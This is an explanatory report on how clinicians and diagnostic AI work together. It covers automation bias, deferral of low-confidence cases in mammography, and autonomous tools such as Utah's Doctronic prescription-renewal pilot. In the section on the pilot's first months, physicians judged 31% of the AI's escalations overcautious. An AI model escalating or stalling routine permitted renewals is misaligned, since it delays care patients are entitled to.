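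Overlap also increases when clinicians give the AI their opinion first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American clinicians, using the same six cases as Goh and colleagues. Some clinicians pasted in only the case, while others added their own answers. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard those answers, but this did not always work. In a sample of 58 transcripts, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician had provided them, compared with 3% where they had not. A clinician who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly relying on their own opinion.

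Correlation neglect and automation neglect can partly cancel each other out. If the doctor in the pneumonia example gives the flag half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale, where evidence adds up), they estimate a 62% chance of pneumonia. That is too high if the AI responded only to the shadow (40% is right) and too low if it had entirely separate evidence (80% is right). Telling this doctor to trust the AI more, or less, would improve the estimate in one case and worsen it in the other. Telling them what the AI based its flag on would be more useful.

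### Judging before seeing the advice

The most obvious remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form hypotheses first and then check any disagreement, but offers this as a concept, not a tested method. When Everett and colleagues tested it, clinicians who went first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after revising their answers. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%.

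The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for the patient. The result of Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis was in the same direction. According to Qian, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other.

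The trial may still underestimate the value of having clinicians judge first. Judging first is meant to help them catch the AI's errors, and this AI made few. When the AI is this accurate, any arrangement that keeps clinicians close to its answers will score well. The trial's results may also mislead about other deliberate friction, such as a delay before the advice appears or a question clinicians must answer before accepting it. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing, and Amin and colleagues cite 2021 work on them by Buçinca and colleagues.

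Suppose, again with invented numbers, that friction doubles the share of errors clinicians catch from 20% to 40%, but also lowers the share of correct answers they accept from 95% to 92%. With an AI that is right half the time, joint accuracy rises from 57.5% to 66%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it falls from 87.5% to 86.8%. An experiment that plants errors in half of the advice can therefore make a remedy look excellent when it would slightly reduce accuracy in practice.

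Clinicians' impressions don't help much in choosing between arrangements. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of clinicians in each group said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. But among the clinicians who assessed each case before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

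### Explanations and displayed confidence

In the older experiments, explanations did not, on average, help clinicians notice when the AI's reasoning was faulty, as they are meant to. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the pair's performance.

A larger experiment with radiologists seems more encouraging. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those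 who saw the plain answer. The list of five produced no significant gain over the control group.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the LLM's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% with the plain answer, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. The LLM was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%), so those radiologists had better advice to follow. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Step-by-step reasoning may be useful because it makes good advice more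 convincing, which raises c without changing e.

When the first diagnosis in the LLM's list of five was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, even though the list offered four alternatives. Each diagnosis came with a short justification, which may have made the first one more persuasive. The LLM also erred on different cases depending on the format, so some of the wrong diagnoses in the list may have been more tempting than those in other formats.

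In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered alone, then after seeing the LLM's answer, and again after seeing its reasoning. Misleading LLM answers tended to leave the physicians' answers unchanged or make them worse. Here too, showing the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

A more direct approach is to show users how confident the AI is. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch recommended this after the mammography experiment, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard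 test, plus a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light showed the average rating from three LLMs of different families, which had in effect checked the recommendation for the physician, rather than ChatGPT's own confidence. Other LLMs can probably detect an error that a researcher has planted in otherwise good advice. They may be much worse at detecting ChatGPT's own errors, because models trained on similar text may make the same ones. The light would then be green when the physician most needed a warning. Half of the recommendations were also flawed, which makes any added caution look more useful. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how much of the 7.6 points remains.

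### Training clinicians to use AI

The physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of training. The training may have made them less vulnerable, but the trial could not show this because every participant had received it.

The same problem affects the most favourable result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial completed by 58 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use LLMs. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4%, and those who had only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points is far larger than the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found among untrained Americans. Both groups in Pakistan had been trained, so the trial measured the value of access to an LLM and can't show whether training explains the larger difference.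 The physicians without an LLM also scored much lower than their American counterparts, who scored 74%, which left far more room for improvement.

The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that simpler changes can achieve part of what people hope training will achieve. Its clinicians gained 7 to 10 points from using GPT-4, while clinicians in a trial a year earlier had gained 2 points on the same six cases. The researchers credit the way their software compared and criticised the two sets of answers. They had also shown each clinician how to paste in the whole case, which takes a minute to teach and guaranteed that the model received all the facts. Only 8% of their participants had never used such a tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial by the researchers' count. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain.

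None of this has yet made clinicians and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. The assisted physicians in Pakistan still scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone, and the best arrangement in the American trial only came close to the AI's own score.

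## Dividing cases between AI and clinician by confidence

When a clinician and an AI both judge every case, the clinician has to decide when to believe the AI, and often decides badly. A hospital can avoid many of these decisions by letting the AI decide the cases where it is reliable and pass the rest to a clinician, an approach computer scientists call deferral. Most of the evidence comes from mammography, because screening programmes hold large numbers of images, most of them normal, and researchers can check the readings against biopsies and later screening rounds.

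### Two thresholds and a middle band

A deferral rule for reading scans usually works like this:

1. The model gives each scan a score. Its developers calibrate the score against past cases so that it works as a probability. Of 10,000 patients with a score of 0.1%, about ten should turn out to have the disease.
2. The AI clears every scan that scores below a lower threshold, and no clinician looks at it.
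3. Above an upper threshold, the AI sends the patient for further tests or, in more cautious versions, warns a clinician.
4. Clinicians read the scans in the uncertain band between the two thresholds.
5. Clinicians also read a random sample of the cleared scans, and the hospital keeps track of who later falls ill.

The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation on past mammograms in which the AI alone handled the cases it rated least and most suspicious. This would have reduced radiologists' workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with non-inferior sensitivity.

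An accurate model can still be badly calibrated. If a software update halved every score, the model would still rank patients in the same order, so tests of how well it separates ill people from healthy ones would give the same result. But patients with up to twice the intended risk would fall below the lower threshold.

### When clearing a case costs less than reviewing it

The simplest rule for the lower threshold uses four quantities: the probability p that the patient has the disease, the chance h that a clinician would find it if present, the harm M from a miss, and the burden R of a review.

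If the AI clears the case, the expected cost is pM. If a clinician reviews it, the hospital pays R and still misses the disease with probability p(1 − h), so the expected cost is R + p(1 − h)M. Clearing is cheaper when pM is less than R + p(1 − h)M, which simplifies to

p × h × M < R

The left side is the expected harm that a review would prevent. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a review (M = 1,000R) and clinicians find 80% of disease (h = 0.8), the AI should clear a case only if p is below 1 in 800, or 0.125%. If clinicians found only 40%, the limit would rise to 1 in 400, because each review would prevent less harm.

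The rule depends heavily on calibration. The table shows what happens when the AI clears 10,000 patients with a score of 0.1%, just under the limit.

| | Score is correct | True risk is three times the score |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 30 |
| Found if a clinician had looked | 8 | 24 |
| Harm from clearing | 8,000R | 24,000R |
| Saving on reviews | 10,000R | 10,000R |
| Result | Gain of 2,000R | Loss of 14,000R |

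A perfectly calibrated model would make the same error if the hospital moved it to a clinic where the disease was three times as common. For a rare disease, the true risk would be about three times the score, so the score threshold should drop from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 2,400. Staff would have little reason to suspect a problem, because nearly all the patients would still be healthy and most scores would look the same.

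The rule leaves out the harm that reviews do through false alarms. A hospital can add this harm to R, which raises the threshold. It should also use the clinicians' h for low-scoring cases rather than their average h, since disease that the AI barely detects is probably hard for people to see too. The hospital doesn't have to estimate p and h separately, because their product is the rate at which clinicians find disease when they review low-scoring cases.

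### A threshold that stopped working

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, show that a threshold set on older images can be wrong for newer ones. They ran Google's mammography AI at two NHS screening services in London without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold for recalling women using images that were about eight years old. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

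After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI ranked cases as well as before, scoring a breast with cancer above one without it about 98% of the time in both the old and the new data. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the problem. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged with a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged with its predecessor.

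Kelly and colleagues noticed the error quickly because it produced too many recalls. If the shift had lowered the scores instead, the AI would have recalled fewer women and might have looked better than before. If the AI were clearing cases below a threshold, such a shift would make it miss more cancers, and the hospital might not find out for months or years. Cancer is also too rare for weekly counts to help much. The 9,266 women in the London study included only 73 with cancers found by screening.

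### Learning when to defer

A rule with one fixed value of h doesn't account for how clinicians' performance varies with the AI's score. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) learns this variation from past cases. Its developers, mostly at Google and DeepMind, published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), the preliminary version, explains how it works.

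CoDoC uses past cases for which the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are known. It sorts them into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so, and estimates how the scores are spread within each group. It can then calculate, for any score, whether the clinician or the AI is more likely to be right. The hospital chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better by that weighting. For a new patient, it needs only the AI's score. It doesn't alter the diagnostic model, so it can be used even when the manufacturer doesn't allow changes.

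Hospitals could also try many pairs of thresholds on past cases and keep the best. But when those cases include few cancers, many pairs do equally well and the choice between them is arbitrary. CoDoC avoids this by smoothing the estimated curves. The two methods gave nearly identical results on the large datasets, and CoDoC did better on a small one.

The results in mammography were impressive:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
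|---|---|---|
| UK: two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| UK: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| UK: CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| New York: one reader | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| New York: AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| New York: CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 96.7% | 90.9% |

Sensitivity looks low in the UK because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months. The UK specificities imply about a fifth fewer false positives (the abstract gives 25%). Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The New York test included only about 30 cancers, so its sensitivity figures are much less certain.

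Deferring an AI's low-confidence cases to clinicians improves overall accuracy only if the clinicians are more accurate than the AI on those cases. Suppose that in 100 cases, an AI gets 98% of its 70 high-confidence cases right and 70% of the other 30, for a total of 89.6. Deferring those 30 to clinicians raises the total to 92.6 if they get 80% right, but lowers it to 86.6 if they get only 60% right.

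Dvijotham and colleagues found a similar limit with tuberculosis. They used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, five commercial AI programs and the readings of three radiologists. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the programs, but did not improve on the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten deferral bands and trained the rule on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still hardly improved on those two programs, so their scores were almost no help in predicting which X-rays the radiologists would read better. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

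Google DeepMind (2023) described the work as "purely theoretical" because it used historic data. The clinicians had read those cases as part of ordinary practice, without knowing that an AI would have deferred some of them. They may read differently when they see only the cases the AI has deferred.

Clinicians' behaviour also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Unlike in CoDoC's workflow, they could see the AI's output, but a deferral rule trained on their first-year opinions would still be out of date a year later.

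### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

PRAIM, the German study of 463,094 women mentioned earlier, tested a cautious form of deferral in routine screening. It followed a study of past mammograms by Leibig and colleagues, in which AI cleared the normal cases and assisted radiologists with the others. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the combination in that earlier study had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist and 84.6% and 91.3% for the AI alone.

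*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 12 sites and 119 radiologists. The software came from Vara, a company listed among the researchers' affiliations. It tagged about 57% of examinations as normal in the reading list. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a warning only if the radiologist had read the images and called them clear. Radiologists still read every examination and made every decision.

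The adjusted detection rates given earlier, 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, amount to an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly less common with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without. The safety net showed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the other reader might have caught some of them. About 60% of the extra cancers found with AI were in situ, so some of the increase may be overdiagnosis, as in MASAI.

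The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination and could see the normal tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI software and switched to their usual program for the others, partly because their usual program had better tools for studying suspicious images. As a result, the AI group contained more easy cases, with 59.4% of its examinations tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

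Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether they had a normal tag. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the correction. The correction goes in the right direction, since the AI group started with fewer suspicious examinations, but it can't account for anything else that made radiologists switch, such as a worrying shadow on an image without a tag. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, they found almost no effect (0.8%), but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizeable bias is still possible. Assigning the software at random would have avoided the problem.

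PRAIM also shows how the clearing rule would work with real patients, because radiologists read the examinations that the AI considered normal.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Examinations per cancer found | About 7,700 | About 4,300 |

In the control group, p × h was about 1 in 4,300. By the simple rule, the AI should clear these examinations unless missing a cancer is more than 4,300 times as bad as a review, so it should clear them if M = 1,000R. A review here means two readings, any consensus meeting, and a share of the distress and expense of recalling 1,137 women who turned out not to have cancer.

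However, this calculation uses an average, and examinations just below the threshold carry more risk than those far below it. The group can therefore pass the test even if clinicians ought to review its riskiest examinations. The lower yield in the AI group might mean that the tag made radiologists less careful, but they recalled a slightly larger share of normal-tagged women than the control group did (1.2% versus 1.1%). Chance and the radiologists' choice of software may explain the lower yield.

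Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group came from examinations tagged normal, so leaving those examinations unread could not have changed detection much.

### A prospective test of clearing

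A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot prospectively tested AI clearing of mammograms in a study of 31,301 women, comparing it in parallel with standard reading by two radiologists (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). In the AI strategy, the software classified low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

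Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto calls this non-inferior, but according to the trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, it was not, so the strategy failed one of its main tests. There were about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found, roughly the same ratio as in standard screening, and many programmes would probably accept that. The extra recalls can't have come from the cleared examinations, so they must have come from the ones that radiologists read with AI support. A programme might reduce them by changing that support while still letting AI clear examinations.

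The women whose mammograms the AI cleared also had the standard double reading. This was a sensible protection, and it let the researchers see what the AI would have missed. But it also means that none of these women got an all-clear based on the AI alone.

### Arguments for separate roles

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* argues that confidence alone is a poor basis for dividing cases. CoDoC accepts the AI's opinion whenever the AI is more reliable than the clinician, even when that opinion is a cancer diagnosis. The paper would send such a patient to a clinician because the decision is so serious. It proposes three routes (AI only, clinician only, and clinician with AI), chosen by criteria that include the patient's history, the importance of the decision, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and clinicians.

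Its worked example is COBIx, a program that reads biopsies of the large bowel:

| Biopsy | Who decides |
|---|---|
| AI confident it is normal, and the bowel looked normal during endoscopy | AI alone |
| AI confident it is normal, but the bowel looked abnormal | Pathologist |
| AI confident it is abnormal | Pathologist, with the AI's finding |
| AI not confident | Pathologist, who may ask for the AI's prediction |
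| Possible condition the AI never learned, such as a complication of a transplant | Pathologist |

The endoscopy check is the best part of this design because the doctor who looked inside the bowel has evidence that isn't on the slide, so a normal endoscopy serves as a second opinion. But the example is only a proposal, and the paper does not report how many diseased biopsies would go through the AI-only route. David Snead and Simon Graham, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded the pathology AI company Histofy.

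The paper also argues on moral grounds that a clinician who has to approve every AI output can become a "liability sink", blamed for errors they had no realistic way of detecting. If the AI decides some cases alone, the clinician is no longer answerable for those. Someone still has to be, though, and the paper concedes that the clinicians who audit the cleared cases could become liability sinks too.

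Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue, based on research on automation bias and neglect, that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Their 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology* sets out three arrangements. In an AI-first workflow, the AI might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. In a doctor-first workflow, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI then drafts the report. With case allocation, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest. A hospital could switch between these, for instance using AI-first reading overnight and doctor-first reading when teaching residents.

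Only case allocation is a form of deferral. The other two divide the steps of each case, so omissions in an AI-written history can still mislead the radiologist. Experiments show that clinicians often use AI advice badly, but that doesn't mean separation works better. If the clinicians are worse than the AI at the deferred cases, as in the invented example above, separation does worse than the AI alone. Rajpurkar and Topol seem aware of this gap in the argument, since they ask hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy and later outcomes, and to publish the results.

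*Five Degrees of Separation*, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, compared ordinary AI advice with a different kind of separation, in which one clinician judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI disagrees, a second clinician does the same, and the majority decides. This method was most accurate in three of four medical settings, at 87% for MRI scans, 89% for X-rays and 85% for endoscopy. Showing the AI's advice directly was most accurate only for heart tracings, at 82%. The method uses a second clinician for every disagreement, so part of its advantage may come from the extra person. The method also can't correct a mistake that the first clinician and the AI both make.

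### Hard cases, lost practice and blind spots

The delegated-autonomy paper lists several drawbacks of its proposal. One is that having AI clear a given share of cases saves a smaller share of the work, because easy cases take less time. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Normal-tagged examinations made up 59% of the total but, by a rough estimate, only 46% of the reading time. Radiologists would also spend the whole day on the more demanding images, and no study described here measured how that affects their accuracy.

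Clinicians may also lose their sense of what is normal. If the AI had cleared every normal-tagged examination in PRAIM, the cancer rate among those left for radiologists would have risen from about 6 to 14 per 1,000. Radiologists could reasonably become more suspicious, because cancer would be more common in the images they saw. But if they remained as suspicious with unsorted patients, for example when the software broke down or they moved to a hospital without it, they might recall too many healthy women. Trainees would be worse affected, since they usually learn on simple cases first. A hospital could keep some normal examinations for teaching and practice, but it would then save less time.

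A third objection is that clinicians can't catch errors in cases they never see. This is a serious problem when the AI is confident but wrong about something a clinician would have recognised. The delegated-autonomy paper mentions a prostate cancer program that performed poorly on some unusual forms of the disease. A hospital that knows about such a weakness can send those cases to a pathologist, but a rule based on confidence doesn't protect against weaknesses nobody has discovered. The same model may also run in hundreds of hospitals and make the same mistake in all of them, while human readers tend to make different ones.

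If clinicians can't see a certain kind of tumour that the AI also misses, h is zero and reviewing the image would not have helped. Such shared blind spots are therefore no reason to prefer human review, but they make clearing look safer than it is. The 20 and 25 cancers in PRAIM's normal-tagged examinations are only those that somebody found. Eisemann and colleagues will need two to three years of follow-up to count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

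Random checks of cleared cases have the same limitation, but they can still show whether clearing satisfies the simple rule. If clinicians review 3,000 cleared cases and find no disease, the rate at which they would find it is probably below 1 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), which is the limit when M = 1,000R. However, they may also find none because they have become worse at finding disease. If h fell from 0.8 to 0.4 because they had lost practice, the checks would find half as many missed cases, and the rule would seem to justify clearing even more. A hospital could guard against this by adding old scans with known, subtle disease to the sample and recording how many the reviewers find.

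## Routine tasks that AI handles without case-by-case review

When a hospital lets AI clear scans that nobody else reads, the AI is working autonomously. Prescribing is starting to become autonomous too. In Utah, a chatbot interviews patients and decides whether to renew their medicines, and the state's agreement with the chatbot's maker reduces doctors' checks in stages. In the last stage, physicians would check only a sample of renewals, which is level A3 on the autonomy gradient.

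### Five conditions for letting AI act alone

A task is a good candidate if it meets five conditions:

- The inputs are narrow. The AI needs only a few kinds of information and can detect when one is missing or unusable.
- The actions form a closed list, such as "refer" or "test again in a year".
- There is a reference standard, so somebody can find out whether a decision was right.
- A wrong decision does little harm, and there is time to reverse it.
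- Escalation is reliable. The AI hands over any case that reaches a stated limit, and a clinician is free to take it.

The conditions can work against each other. An AI that asks few questions is easier to test, but it can't escalate a case for a stomach ulcer the patient never mentioned. Harm is reversible only if somebody notices it in time.

### Eyes, chest X-rays and skin

The oldest example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye doctor, advises another test in 12 months, or reports that the images are too poor to use.

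Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial that year, with 900 participants at ten primary care sites. The software flagged 87.2% of the people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of the others, judged against specialists' readings of more detailed images. It missed about one case in eight, which is tolerable mainly because the disease usually advances slowly and patients repeat the test every year. If the misses were independent, two tests in a row would miss about one case in 60, but the software may well miss the same eye again.

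In a later trial, published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues tested whether the AI increased screening among 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone in the group offered an AI test at the diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Without an imperfect AI test, many patients would not be tested at all, and supporters of AI prescribing make the same argument.

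Chest X-rays are harder because one film can show many diseases. ChestLink, a program that reports normal films without a radiologist, received European certification in 2022. When Plesner and colleagues ran it on past films from 1,529 Danish patients, it passed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films to a radiologist and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would have taken about 8.5% of the films off the radiologists' list, and one in 13 of those was abnormal. That share would be smaller where fewer patients are ill. The researchers classed only one of the ten missed films as critical. The saving was small because a program that misses so few abnormal films also has to send many normal ones to a radiologist.

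In England, some NHS hospitals use a program called DERM to assess close-up photographs of skin lesions when a GP suspects cancer. A hospital can have a dermatologist check the lesions that DERM calls harmless, or let DERM discharge those patients without that check. In May 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new treatments and technologies, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. Evidence on black and brown skin was particularly limited.

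| Condition | Retinopathy | Normal chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs of both eyes | One film, many possible diseases | Photograph of one lesion |
| Actions | Refer, retest in a year, or report poor images | Clear or pass to a radiologist | Discharge or pass to a dermatologist |
| Reference standard | Specialists with better images | Radiologists' opinions and later scans | Biopsy, but seldom for lesions that look harmless |
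| If the AI misses disease | Another test within a year | No planned second test | No planned second test |
| Escalation | Works if the patient keeps the eye appointment | Radiologist reads the film | Dermatologist sees the photograph or patient |

Retinopathy screening meets the conditions best. If DERM wrongly discharges a patient with an early melanoma, the patient has no later appointment where someone would catch the mistake, so a hospital using DERM without clinician review has to arrange its own way of finding missed cases.

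### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth practice, signed such an agreement in October 2025, and its renewal service opened in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

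1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests that are due.
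4. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a Utah-licensed physician.
5. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and may send it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

The AI may not start a drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

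The list has about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a memo of 6 May by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

Physicians review less as the pilot goes on:

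| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results. The state decides when the results are good enough.

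Utah has since approved narrower pilots. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, but only for stable patients who have a psychiatrist and have not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Nolla Health's AI, unlike Doctronic's, can write first prescriptions, but only for acne and only from a short list of treatments that patients put on the skin, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Starting a treatment requires a diagnosis, which a renewal doesn't, but patients can usually just stop using an acne cream if it irritates their skin.

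### The first five months

The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet: the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

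| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

The 65 matter most for safety, because those patients would have received the drug if a physician had not had to approve it first. The 87 caused delay and inconvenience. Doctronic could reduce that number by making the AI less cautious, which co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said it can do, but the state says it is in no hurry.

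Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, with at least one of two physicians approving 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had queried, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99% of them. The share that neither physician approved is more informative. It was 3% of recommended renewals, or about 22 of every 1,000 requests.

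Before there were any results from Utah, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. That figure seems to come from a study by Doctronic's own scientists, which the company included in its application. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study is poor evidence about whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

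The disagreements in the pilot seem mild so far. At about three months, the state's page on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed their risk as none, minor, or minor to moderate, and reported no serious safety incidents. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is sensible because physicians differ on borderline cases, so no AI can agree with all of them.

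But the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the interview did not reveal a patient's failing kidneys, the physician reading it would not know about them, and both the AI and the physician would approve the renewal. Reviewers of written notes in Kenya had the same limitation.

### What a run of clean reviews can prove

Suppose reviewers examine n cases and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

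(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Applied to the Utah pilots, the rule gives these limits:

| Cases without a serious error | Stage | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla stops approving beforehand | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic stops approving beforehand | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla moves to sampling | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic moves to sampling | 0.24% |
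| 3,000 | | 0.1% |

A state that allows 100,000 renewals a year based on 250 cases without a serious error has not ruled out 1,200 serious errors a year, a rate of 1.2%. The true rate may be far lower, and could be zero. A single serious error among the 250 cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.9%.

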